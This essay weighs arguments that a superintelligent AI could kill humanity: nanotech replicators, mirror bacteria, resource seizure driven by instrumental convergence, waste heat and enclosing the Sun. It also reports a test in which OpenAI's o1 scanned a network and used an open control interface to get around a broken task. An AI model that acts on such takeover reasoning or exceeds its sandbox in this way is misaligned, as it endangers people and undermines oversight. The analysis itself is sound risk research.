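A replicator that worked in a laboratory might not survive in the wild. Freitas and Merkle quote a scientist named Vogel, who predicted in 2001 that a robot able to move through space, recognise a chemically complex environment and copy itself would "remain the fabric of dreams". Swimming bacteria do all three, so the combination is clearly possible, but it is much less clear that a machine unlike a bacterium could do the same. Freitas and Merkle's own assembler would copy itself only in what they call a very specialized environment.

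To feed itself in a forest, a machine would need equipment to digest plants and turn the useful molecules into the reactive forms its tools require. It would have to carry all this equipment and be able to copy it.

The chemical case against grey goo is that a machine's digestive equipment would end up resembling a living cell. Each step of digestion needs something that grips one kind of molecule, ignores thousands of others and drives a single reaction. Enzymes do this partly by changing shape, but anything that flexible also shakes violently at ordinary temperatures, so a rigid arm holding an enzyme could not place atoms accurately. A machine that needs enzymes also needs something like a ribosome to make them. Its rigid arms would then have little to do except build more rigid arms, and an ordinary cell without them would probably grow faster.

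Small parts inside the machine would also stick together unless a liquid separated them, and water is the best liquid for most of the reactions that cells use. But building diamond requires a good vacuum, because water or air would spoil the highly reactive atoms on its unfinished surface. The machine would have to take in feedstock and get rid of waste without letting gas leak into the vacuum. Pumping out the leaks might take more energy than the machine could supply, if pumps that small are possible at all.

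Some of these obstacles are less serious than they sound. Chemists already have small, rigid catalysts, although these are generally less active than enzymes. Electricity or moving parts could carry power through a vacuum wall that fuel molecules could not cross. A designer could also use living cells to digest the forest and dry machines to make a few special parts. Such a hybrid would avoid the hardest chemistry, but it could feed no faster than its cells did.

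The chemical case is therefore good evidence that a free-living diamond machine would be extremely hard to design, but weaker evidence that designing one is impossible. It is most convincing about speed, because Freitas's two-hour estimate requires a machine that outpaces every known bacterium while consuming unprocessed plants, and nothing in chemistry or biology suggests how to build one.

### Factories that stay indoors

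Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued against using free-living replicators on practical grounds, saying that manufacturing systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient (Drexler, 2004, *You have been 'grey gooed'*).

A machine inside a factory doesn't have to find food, digest it, move around or contain instructions for building itself, as it would if it had to operate alone. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a desktop-sized factory that would turn simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas or propane, into diamond-like products. Somebody would have to supply the gas, electricity and cooling, and the factory would stop working without them.

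Phoenix and Drexler removed the accident from the grey goo scenario, because a factory can't escape and reproduce in the wild. But industrial growth could still be exponential. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler said that nanofactories would be able to build more nanofactories, so their number could keep doubling for as long as somebody connected them to fuel and power.

An AI would have the same engineering reasons to prefer factories. Its factories would run on natural gas and electricity, so it would have little need to digest forests. Free-living replicators would appeal to it mainly if people could still cut off its power or bomb its factories. In that case it would want them as weapons or as a way to hide, and they would feed on the biosphere to keep running.

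### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In Yudkowsky's more recent scenario, the machines are free-living but don't feed on living things. An AI first builds simple nanomachines, which then make "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. They resemble Freitas's grey dust with a weapon added. titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to Yudkowsky's September 2021 Twitter post and found no scientific paper that used it.

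Yudkowsky expects such machines to beat living things because a material breaks at its weakest joint. A protein is a long, folded chain. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, run along the chain, but much weaker forces usually hold the folds in place. He has compared a protein to spaghetti stuck together by static cling. In diamond, covalent bonds run in every direction. A tiny machine built like diamond might tear open human cells while our white blood cells could do nothing to it.

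Yudkowsky also offers an explanation for why evolution never produced diamond machinery. Natural selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. Diamond machinery might need several new parts that are useless without each other, but an engineer can plan them all together. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, although bacteria benefit greatly from the ones that turn their tails.

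In some of his shorter statements, Yudkowsky wrongly contrasted proteins with "covalently bonded" machines. Covalent bonds run the whole length of every protein and sometimes hold its folds together too. His longer explanation, about the weakest joint, is mostly right, but bond strength alone doesn't determine how strong a material is. He accepts that the individual bonds in bone mineral are about as strong as those in diamond, and that bone breaks more easily largely because of faults in its structure.

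Strength is also a poor guide to whether a machine can copy itself. An enzyme can pick up and release a molecule because the bonds between them are weak. The germanium tool failed in simulation because its bonds were strong. Cells can break a damaged protein into its building blocks and reuse them, whereas a machine would have to dismantle a broken diamond part almost atom by atom. Yudkowsky may be right that a diamond machine would be a formidable weapon, but the argument about bonds doesn't explain how it would feed itself or reproduce.

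Diamondoid bacteria would avoid some of the problems of digesting a forest, since air is a much simpler mixture than wood. But they would still have to make diamond from carbon dioxide inside a sealed compartment about the size of a bacterium, surrounded by oxygen and water vapour.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI much smarter than people could do at least as well as in this scenario, and would probably find something better. If diamondoid bacteria turn out to be impossible, the AI could still look for another method. But he chose this example because he thought its physics was secure, so showing that the physics is doubtful should make his general claim somewhat less convincing, even if an AI would still have plenty of other ways to kill people.

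### What an AI could speed up

titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Predictions in this field have a poor record. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010, and Drexler had earlier given 2015 as a rough date. The obvious objection to titotal's estimate is that an AI would not work at the current rate.

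Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made this objection in a reply to titotal. He agreed that ordinary human research would probably not produce such machines within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it in a few years. Nobody knows how many experiments or how much computing the task would take, so his estimates ranged widely. A million superintelligences could do far more of both than people have so far, and he thought there was a fair chance this would be enough.

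| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond-like nanofactory that can copy itself is possible | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Some self-copying machine more impressive than existing life is possible, in any material | about 95% | above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build something like a powerful nanofactory within a few years | about 50% | probably not |
| They would build it from diamond-like material | about 5% | not given |

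Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up the 50%, and he suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. Although they disagree strongly about diamond in principle, they nearly agree about what an AI would build. Even Kokotajlo sees only a one in twenty chance that it would use the material Freitas and Yudkowsky described. A machine made of another material might have little use for carbon from living things, and much of Freitas's arithmetic would no longer apply.

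They also disagreed about how long laboratory work would take. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that hired people to do them would have to wait for deliveries, sample preparation and repairs. People would also have to build any fully automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years, and the AI would not yet have nanotechnology to speed this up. Kokotajlo thought people following an AI's instructions could work much faster than they do now, and that the automated laboratory might take a year or two if a whole country helped. titotal replied that somebody in that country would probably warn the rest of the world.

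Simulation could replace some of the experiments. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so physicists use approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI could run many of these at once and might find better approximations. But the simulations of the germanium tool contradicted each other, and only an experiment could have shown which was right. No one simulated the blunt microscope tips that stopped Moriarty's team, either.

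Molecular biology shows how much AI can do when experimental data already exist. Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario began with an AI working out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, can predict the folded shape of most proteins very accurately. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and 16 worked, which is a high success rate for whole genomes. But the models had learned from millions of natural genomes, and the researchers still had to make the viruses to find out which designs worked.

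An AI working on diamond machines would start with only some simulations and a few blurred images, and it would have no working example to copy. It could collect data much faster than Moriarty did, especially if it controlled many laboratories, so it might match a century of human progress in far less time. The week that Yudkowsky allowed in 2006 looks much too short, unless the AI could get nearly everything right without testing. Estimates of a few years or a few decades are harder to rule out, because they depend on the number of unexpected problems that remain, and people haven't got far enough to know how many there are.

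### Living replicators

Bacteria and algae prove that self-copying machines can live outdoors. Algae even do most of what Yudkowsky imagines diamondoid bacteria doing, since they use sunlight to build themselves from air, water and small amounts of other elements. They have not turned the world into algae, because they run short of nutrients and because other organisms eat or infect them. As titotal notes, real bacteria are more fragile than the hypothetical machines, but they already exist. An AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to start from living cells.

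The most immediate concern about a new kind of replicator comes from biology. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. In principle, a bacterium could be made entirely of the opposite forms. Its chemistry would work the same way, but many of the molecules that other organisms use to recognise or attack bacteria would not fit it.

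In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to respond properly, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through many environments and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards creating mirror bacteria, thought that making one was at least a decade away and would take a major effort. The group recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

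Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. Few people defend making a living mirror cell. People disagree more about research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot copy themselves and might make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

The warning depends on predictions about an organism that nobody can safely test. Sceptics point out that a mirror bacterium would be no more efficient than an ordinary one and could not easily use much of the food in nature, so it might grow slowly or fail to establish itself in many places. But unlike grey goo, which is feared for its speed, a mirror bacterium would not need to grow quickly to be dangerous if nothing could stop it.

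Mirror bacteria would kill plants and animals by infecting them, but would leave nearly all of the carbon and energy in the remains. An AI that used them would be removing living things that were in its way. If it also wanted fuel or raw material, it would need another way to collect it afterwards.

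## Why indifference is said to be enough

An AI that could kill everyone, with mirror bacteria or by any other means, would still need a reason to do it. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms offers one that involves no ill will. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI can overpower humans.
2. It gives their survival no weight.
3. More resources serve its goals.
4. Taking what humans are made of, or what they need to live, yields more than it costs.
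5. Nothing else makes sparing them worthwhile.

If all five premises are true, an AI that always does whatever best serves its goals will take the resources, and people will die. The fourth premise sets no minimum on the gain, so the argument can hold even though human bodies contain very little energy.

Each of the usual objections attacks one of the premises.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
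|---|---|
| The necessary machines may be impossible, or people may stop the AI in time | 1 |
| An AI that learns from human writing may care about people at least slightly | 2 |
| Many goals do not call for ever more resources | 3 |
| Asteroids and the Sun hold far more than the biosphere | 4 |
| Collecting living things may not be worth the effort | 4 |
| Humans keep cows, so an AI might keep humans | 5 |
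| Humans could trade with the AI | 5 |

The doubts about diamond machines make the first premise less certain, but an AI might overpower people in some other way. The other four premises are about motive.

### Why almost any goal might call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The drives he described include protecting oneself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

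In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He identified things that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People with very different goals file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to do so.

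Bostrom considered whether an AI without competitors might stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run its own mind. He thought this unlikely, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Even an AI whose goals concerned only one small region of space could use material from elsewhere to plan better and guard that region. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made them correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for its resources.

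This reasoning depends on resources being very easy to obtain. Bostrom pointed out that after the launch of a single working self-copying space probe, its descendants could settle much of the reachable universe. He expected agents without such technology to decide more often that expansion wasn't worthwhile, and he thought the same could be true of agents with equally powerful competitors.

Bostrom mentioned people as a resource only in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Human bodies contain usable matter, but the fourth premise also requires that collecting it be worthwhile for the AI. In his main example, an AI calculating the digits of pi destroys people if it expects to calculate more digits that way than by cooperating with them. Convergence alone doesn't establish that an AI would expect this.

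### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Several philosophers have questioned Bostrom's inference that agents would pursue something because it would be useful to them. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting whether an AI would go after resources likewise requires knowing what it would have to give up to get them.

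Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are unknown. For every way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W) measures how well it satisfies her. He supposes that these numbers are random and favour no outcome in advance. Sia then chooses the action A with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Given any two actions, a Sia with random desires is as likely to prefer the first as the second. She is therefore as likely to prefer leaving resources alone as seizing them.

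Sia's desires can concern what she does along the way as well as how things end, which helps explain the result. If she wanted digits of pi, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to take people apart. If she wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay her.

Gallow does find some convergence. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she will wait on the first day.

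Gallow warns that this last tendency doesn't always favour what people would call power, or even survival, although it might seem to bring back Bostrom's conclusion because more resources often mean more choices. In one example, Sia can choose to stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so she is much more likely to play. He adds that getting rid of humans might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

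Gallow's model is a good test of whether rationality alone would make an AI seek resources, but a weaker guide to the AIs people are likely to build. Companies want AIs that can complete long projects, many of which are easier with more energy or computing power. Whether such AIs would want unlimited amounts depends on the goals they end up with, and Gallow concludes that settling this will take empirical work.

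*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make each one. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Extra energy would do this if it helped with every possible goal, although Tarsney admits that treating real resources this way is an idealization.

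Most real choices involve giving something up, so it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster will rule out the disaster. If an agent wants only one of the ten, it will raise that outcome's chance to 25%, since ruling out another would raise it to only 11%. Predicting the choice requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

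Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with nearly any goal. The resource argument concerns this kind of agent, since it assumes the AI can overpower humans. His result therefore helps explain why an AI might take control, but it doesn't settle what would happen to people afterwards, because the AI would by then have almost all the power whether they lived or died. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, though it usually will when they want different things and neither will give way.

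In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that to predict a catastrophe, one must show not only that AIs would pursue power, but that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

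The bank example is a good objection to anyone who infers disaster directly from the usefulness of resources. It is less effective against the full argument, because an AI that gave human survival no weight would lack the most important of Thorstad's scruples. His objection is strongest as a challenge to the premise that AIs will be indifferent.

### Taking the biosphere as well as the Sun

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. His *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) tries to explain why an AI indifferent to all sentient life would destroy it. Soares argued that the biosphere holds energy the AI could use to do whatever it was already doing better or faster. From memory, he gave the same tenfold ratio between biomass and a day's sunlight that Freitas had calculated.

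Asteroids and other planets hold far more material than the biosphere, and the Sun gives off far more energy. Soares argues that this is no reason for an AI to leave the Earth alone, because it can harvest the Earth as well. If the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect, an indifferent AI gains by burning it, however much energy the Sun provides.

Wood from most forests would probably supply more energy than the AI would use to collect it, since people already cut wood for fuel. A man's body holds about as much energy as an ordinary car might burn in 250 kilometres, so the AI could gain energy by collecting people from a city but might lose energy by fetching one person from a remote valley. That person would still be in danger if the AI took the surrounding forests and farms.

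However, burning the biosphere would take machines as well as energy, and machines that are cutting down a forest can't build solar panels at the same time. One commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI would have limited machines and attention, so burning whatever lives in Antarctica might not be worth the effort, just as people don't exterminate ants even though many would like to be rid of them. Another commenter replied that a capable AI would build more machines.

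Both commenters could be right about different periods. At first, machines would be scarce, and collecting plants might not be the best use of them. Once machines were plentiful and the better jobs were done, even a small net gain would be worth taking. Soares's test is therefore a better guide to whether an indifferent AI would ever use the biosphere than to when it would start.

Soares also gives a reason an AI might hurry. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach, and an AI that set out earlier could reach more of them. Burning the biosphere might speed up its thinking, engineering or space probes.

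The prize would be enormous, but the AI would probably save little time, because the living matter on land holds only about as much energy as a week of the sunlight that falls there. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called the benefit a rounding error in his reply to the post. This reason for haste also applies only to an AI whose goals would benefit from more galaxies. An AI that wanted something on Earth might lose nothing when a galaxy went out of reach.

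An AI that went into space would not necessarily spare the Earth either. Soares says that if it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, the biosphere would freeze. Mercury alone contains enough material for a shell more than a millimetre thick at its own distance from the Sun, although one commenter doubted that the solar system had enough accessible material for a Dyson sphere. The Earth could lose its sunlight even if the AI used Mercury and left the Earth intact, as another commenter suggested it might.

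Soares adds that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, a motive that doesn't depend on how useful their bodies or habitat are.

### Cows, horses and ants

Humans could kill all the cows but haven't. Soares says this is because people don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something they would find more useful. He expects that cultured meat, grown without raising animals, could make the number of cattle collapse, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car. Horses are still around because some people like having them.

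These examples suggest that a weaker species can survive by being useful and hard to replace, or by being liked. Usefulness protects it only until a substitute arrives, and the premise of indifference rules out being liked. The example of cattle also offers little reassurance, since people keep most of them for slaughter.

Soares wrote his post partly in response to *We Don't Trade With Ants*, an essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace. She disputed the claim, sometimes made, that a superintelligent AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace argued that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning narrow spaces, and that people don't trade with them mainly because they can't communicate with them. Humans and an AI could talk to each other, so they might find bargains that humans and ants can't make.

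Soares replies that an AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange that person's atoms into a better trading partner. He adds that it might prefer to make a drone that needed no payment and use the leftover atoms as fuel for its space probes.

Economists have a standard reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. An AI that was better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving them the work where its advantage was smallest. But this assumes that humans keep their land and energy, which an AI able to overpower them could take.

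If the Earth's land were divided equally among people, each share would receive about three megawatts of sunlight, averaged over the year, while a human body runs on about 100 watts. To be worth keeping as trading partners, people would have to offer the AI more than it could get from machines running on the same sunlight. People could improve their chances by living on much less land, but the machines would probably keep getting better.

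Trade is more plausible while an AI still depends on human factories and power stations. One commenter thought trade might last a long time if the AI gained power gradually. Bostrom had already warned against relying on such cooperation, because the AI's behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better without people. Several AIs might be no safer than one, since they could divide the gains among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations.

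Others suggested that an AI might keep people alive to study them. A commenter replied that an AI looking for information would probably stop people from interfering with its instruments, and might scan people in a way that destroyed them. People would be safe only if the AI wanted to know how they behave when left alone and couldn't find out by simulation.

### How complete the indifference must be

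In the comments, Soares accepted that his post was not enough to show that AI will probably kill everyone. It concerned only an AI completely indifferent to people, and he added a sentence at the beginning to make this clearer. The larger argument also requires that AIs are unlikely to care about humans at all. Soares believes this, and he thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He deliberately left the defence of that view to other writings.

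Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of people instead of keeping the real ones, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He would count replacing people as killing humanity, but an AI that did so for this reason would not be indifferent to them. It would have a use for human atoms because of what it valued about humans, a different motive from the one his post defends.

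Another commenter suggested that AIs might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone. The premise of indifference would then be false, even if the AI had no particular affection for people.

Some readers pointed to language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, as evidence that AIs can care. Soares replied that predicting what a caring person would write is not the same as caring.

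Thorstad ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the example, a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked whether it would do this, GPT-4o refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. The reply is good evidence that the model understood the instruction's implied limits. Because of the distinction Soares draws, it is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable AI would do if it had the power to act.

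Thorstad makes the stronger point that an AI's goals can be wrong without being wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody would expect an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly to kill people over it. In a known case of training gone wrong, an AI that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad argues that no such case is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe, and that many of them involve very simple systems. The lack of a severe case among those systems is only modest reassurance, because an AI that could overpower humanity would be very different from them.

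He also describes how an AI could be dangerous without being completely indifferent. It might place some value on people but more on what it would gain by killing them. The second premise is therefore stricter than it has to be. The smaller the gain, the less the AI would have to care about people to spare them.

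## Death as a by-product of industry

An AI could also kill people without wanting anything they have. Industry gives off heat and takes up land, and enough of it would make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Ordinary robots, mines and reactors would be enough for this argument, as long as they could build more of themselves. It doesn't require nanomachines or any use for human atoms. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough guesses from an AI safety organisation, suggests that such an expansion might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere or take the planet apart. Given an AI takeover, it puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and the chance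 that it kills everyone at 15%. It doesn't work out how much industry this would take.

### Panels on the fields

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people starve without anyone having planned it. Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Farming then earns less than covering the same land with solar panels, so one region after another stops farming. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises. Most people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

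They offer the story as a possibility to guard against and call the deaths unintentional. But in the story, machines kill violent protesters as pests, so the outcome also depends on someone directing force at people.

A growing machine industry might soon need farmland for solar panels. A panel that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would average about 35 watts per square metre. Crops cover roughly a tenth of the Earth's land, and panels on all of that area would produce about 26 times as much power as people use now. An industry that started at today's power use would need that much after fewer than five doublings. Deserts would be a better place to start because they are sunny and mostly empty, and they could supply enough power for about six doublings. Panels on all land would supply enough for eight.

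### "Cooked in a very literal sense"

In 2025, Yudkowsky said on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". The quotation appears in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, which summarises Business Insider's report on the episode. ForkLog reported the same remark but described the plants only as nuclear.

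Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is far too little to matter. If energy use doubled six times, the heat would match the present warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added.

The surface balance that Freitas used for replicators applies equally well to reactors and computers. The next table uses it for industry, along with Balbi and Lingam's formula, which accounts for reflected sunlight and the greenhouse effect. The doublings are this report's own calculations, starting from 20 trillion watts.

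| Average surface | Freitas's balance | Doublings | Balbi and Lingam's formula | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C warmer | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ W | 8.9 | 7 × 10¹⁵ W | 8.4 |
| 12°C warmer | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 10.6 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10.1 |
| 100°C | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 14.2 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 13.4 |

An industry using nearly 500 times as much energy as people do now would warm the Earth by 4°C or a little more. With 12°C of warming, the average place would be about as hot as the tropics are today, and the tropics would be much hotter. Crop failures and heatwaves would kill enormous numbers of people long before water boiled.

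Both methods treat the Earth as a single surface with one temperature, and assume that it has had time to warm up. They also leave out water vapour, a greenhouse gas that becomes more plentiful as the air warms. Beyond a certain point, a steamy atmosphere can't radiate heat any faster however hot the ground gets, so the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. The real Earth might reach that point several doublings before the last row of the table.

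The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. Ten thousand trillion watts would heat the top hundred metres of the sea by 4°C in about two years. People would die long before the oceans boiled dry, which would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, or more than three centuries at the highest power in the table, even if no heat escaped to space.

How soon any of this might happen depends on the doubling time. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an article on an energy-industry website, assumes that energy use grows tenfold each century (doubling every 30 years) and concludes that the surface would boil in about 400 years. That is roughly right. Energy use would then be 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which gives a surface temperature of 67°C by Freitas's balance and 94°C by Balbi and Lingam's formula. If AI-run factories doubled their energy use every year, they would warm the Earth by 4°C in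 about nine years and could boil water on its surface in about fourteen.

### Fuel for the heat

Most of today's energy sources couldn't produce ten thousand trillion watts of heat for long. Burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would supply that much for less than seven weeks. There isn't enough land for solar panels to reach that output, and most of the light they absorbed would have warmed the ground anyway.

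Fusion could supply this much power. Seawater contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusing all of it would release around 10³¹ joules. That is a few thousand times the energy needed to boil away the oceans, and enough to last hundreds of thousands of years at the highest power in the table. An AI could also collect sunlight in space and beam the energy down, which would heat the planet in the same way.

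Yudkowsky's remark therefore depends on an AI building a vast number of fusion plants, or something equivalent, on Earth. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant, but the physics is much less doubtful than that of diamondoid replicators, since fusion already powers stars and hydrogen bombs.

### A little sunlight

Even if all the factories were in space, people could die because the AI took the sunlight that Earth needs. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction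 of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars, which is 77 dollars, and points out that Arnault wouldn't give someone 77 dollars just because he has so much more.

The comparison may seem unfair to Arnault, who might well spend 77 dollars on something he cared about. Yudkowsky says he meant only that a powerful mind won't give up resources for a goal it doesn't care about, even a tiny share that it could easily spare.

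He also rejects the idea that people could buy the sunlight. In his example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, but trade still saves it one hour of work and saves the other country five hours. Such gains from trade don't help people whose sunlight the AI could take, unless they could produce more with it than the AI could.

The essay is weaker on why an AI would want all the light. Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he expects training on such problems to make the AIs relentless.

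His main example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

That is good evidence of persistence but much weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because o1's task was narrow and had an obvious end. Yudkowsky also compares AIs to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn, but Stockfish stops when the game is over.

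He also has more technical reasons. An AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that is never satisfied, because doing so would also be good enough. And if training gives an AI a hundred different desires, at least one will probably be easier to satisfy with a little more energy. That desire alone could give the AI a reason to enclose the Sun, unless its other desires outweighed it.

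Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the AIs not caring about people, and even some of his critics accept it on that condition. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, agreed with the conditional claim. The disagreement is about whether the AIs would care. Redwood Research argues that an AI that cared very slightly might be willing to give up a very small share of its resources for people, so the size of the solar system matters a great deal if the AI cares at all.

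Yudkowsky replies that such an AI wouldn't need a big solar system. Eight billion people run on about 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone. (Growing their food would take much more, because plants store only a small part of the light they receive.)

### Leaving a gap

Leaving the Earth its sunlight could require an AI to give up a larger share of the Sun's output than Yudkowsky's figure, depending on where the collectors are. His fraction is correct for the light that reaches the Earth, but the Sun is about 110 times as wide as the Earth, so collectors near the Sun would also have to let through a lot of light that misses the Earth.

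A hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people to see the whole Sun through it. It would let out 1/73,000 of the Sun's output. In Arnault's case, the gift would rise from 77 dollars to about 2.3 million dollars. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth, which would reduce the loss.

The hole would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Collectors could turn edge-on whenever they came between the Earth and the Sun. If the AI instead left a permanent slot all the way around the shell, it would lose about 0.7% of the Sun's light.

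If the collectors around the Sun left no gap for sunlight, the Earth still might not freeze as Soares expected. Unless the collectors stored the energy or sent it elsewhere, they would have to radiate nearly all of it as infrared. If they radiated it evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as many watts as it does now. The air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground, so the surface temperature is hard to predict. But plants can't live on infrared, so the crops would die and people would have only stored food and whatever they could grow under lamps.

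An unfinished swarm would be dangerous too. If its collectors were scattered at random, the Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight when the swarm was less than seven doublings from complete, and half when it was one doubling from complete.

### Taking the planet apart

Pulling all of the Earth's matter apart against its own gravity would take at least the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a ball of uniform density, this is:

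U = 3GM² / 5R

The energy needed to take the Earth apart against its own gravity is 3GM²/5R if its density is uniform, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and R is its radius. This comes to about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The real figure is about a tenth higher because the Earth is denser in the middle. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a week. The sunlight that falls on the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply it.

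An AI could therefore take the Earth apart quickly only after it had enclosed much of the Sun. If it used 1% of the Sun's output at 10% efficiency, it would need about 19 years. People would probably have lost their sunlight by then.

Dismantling Earth would also produce extreme heat. If an AI spread the work over a thousand years and released only 1% of the energy required as heat at the surface, the ground would average nearly 1,000°C. This would kill any remaining people long before the planet was noticeably smaller.

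Lifting a kilogram of rock out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and most asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome. An AI that wanted building material would therefore have good reason to use Mercury and the asteroids first, and would mine the Earth only if it still had a use for more.

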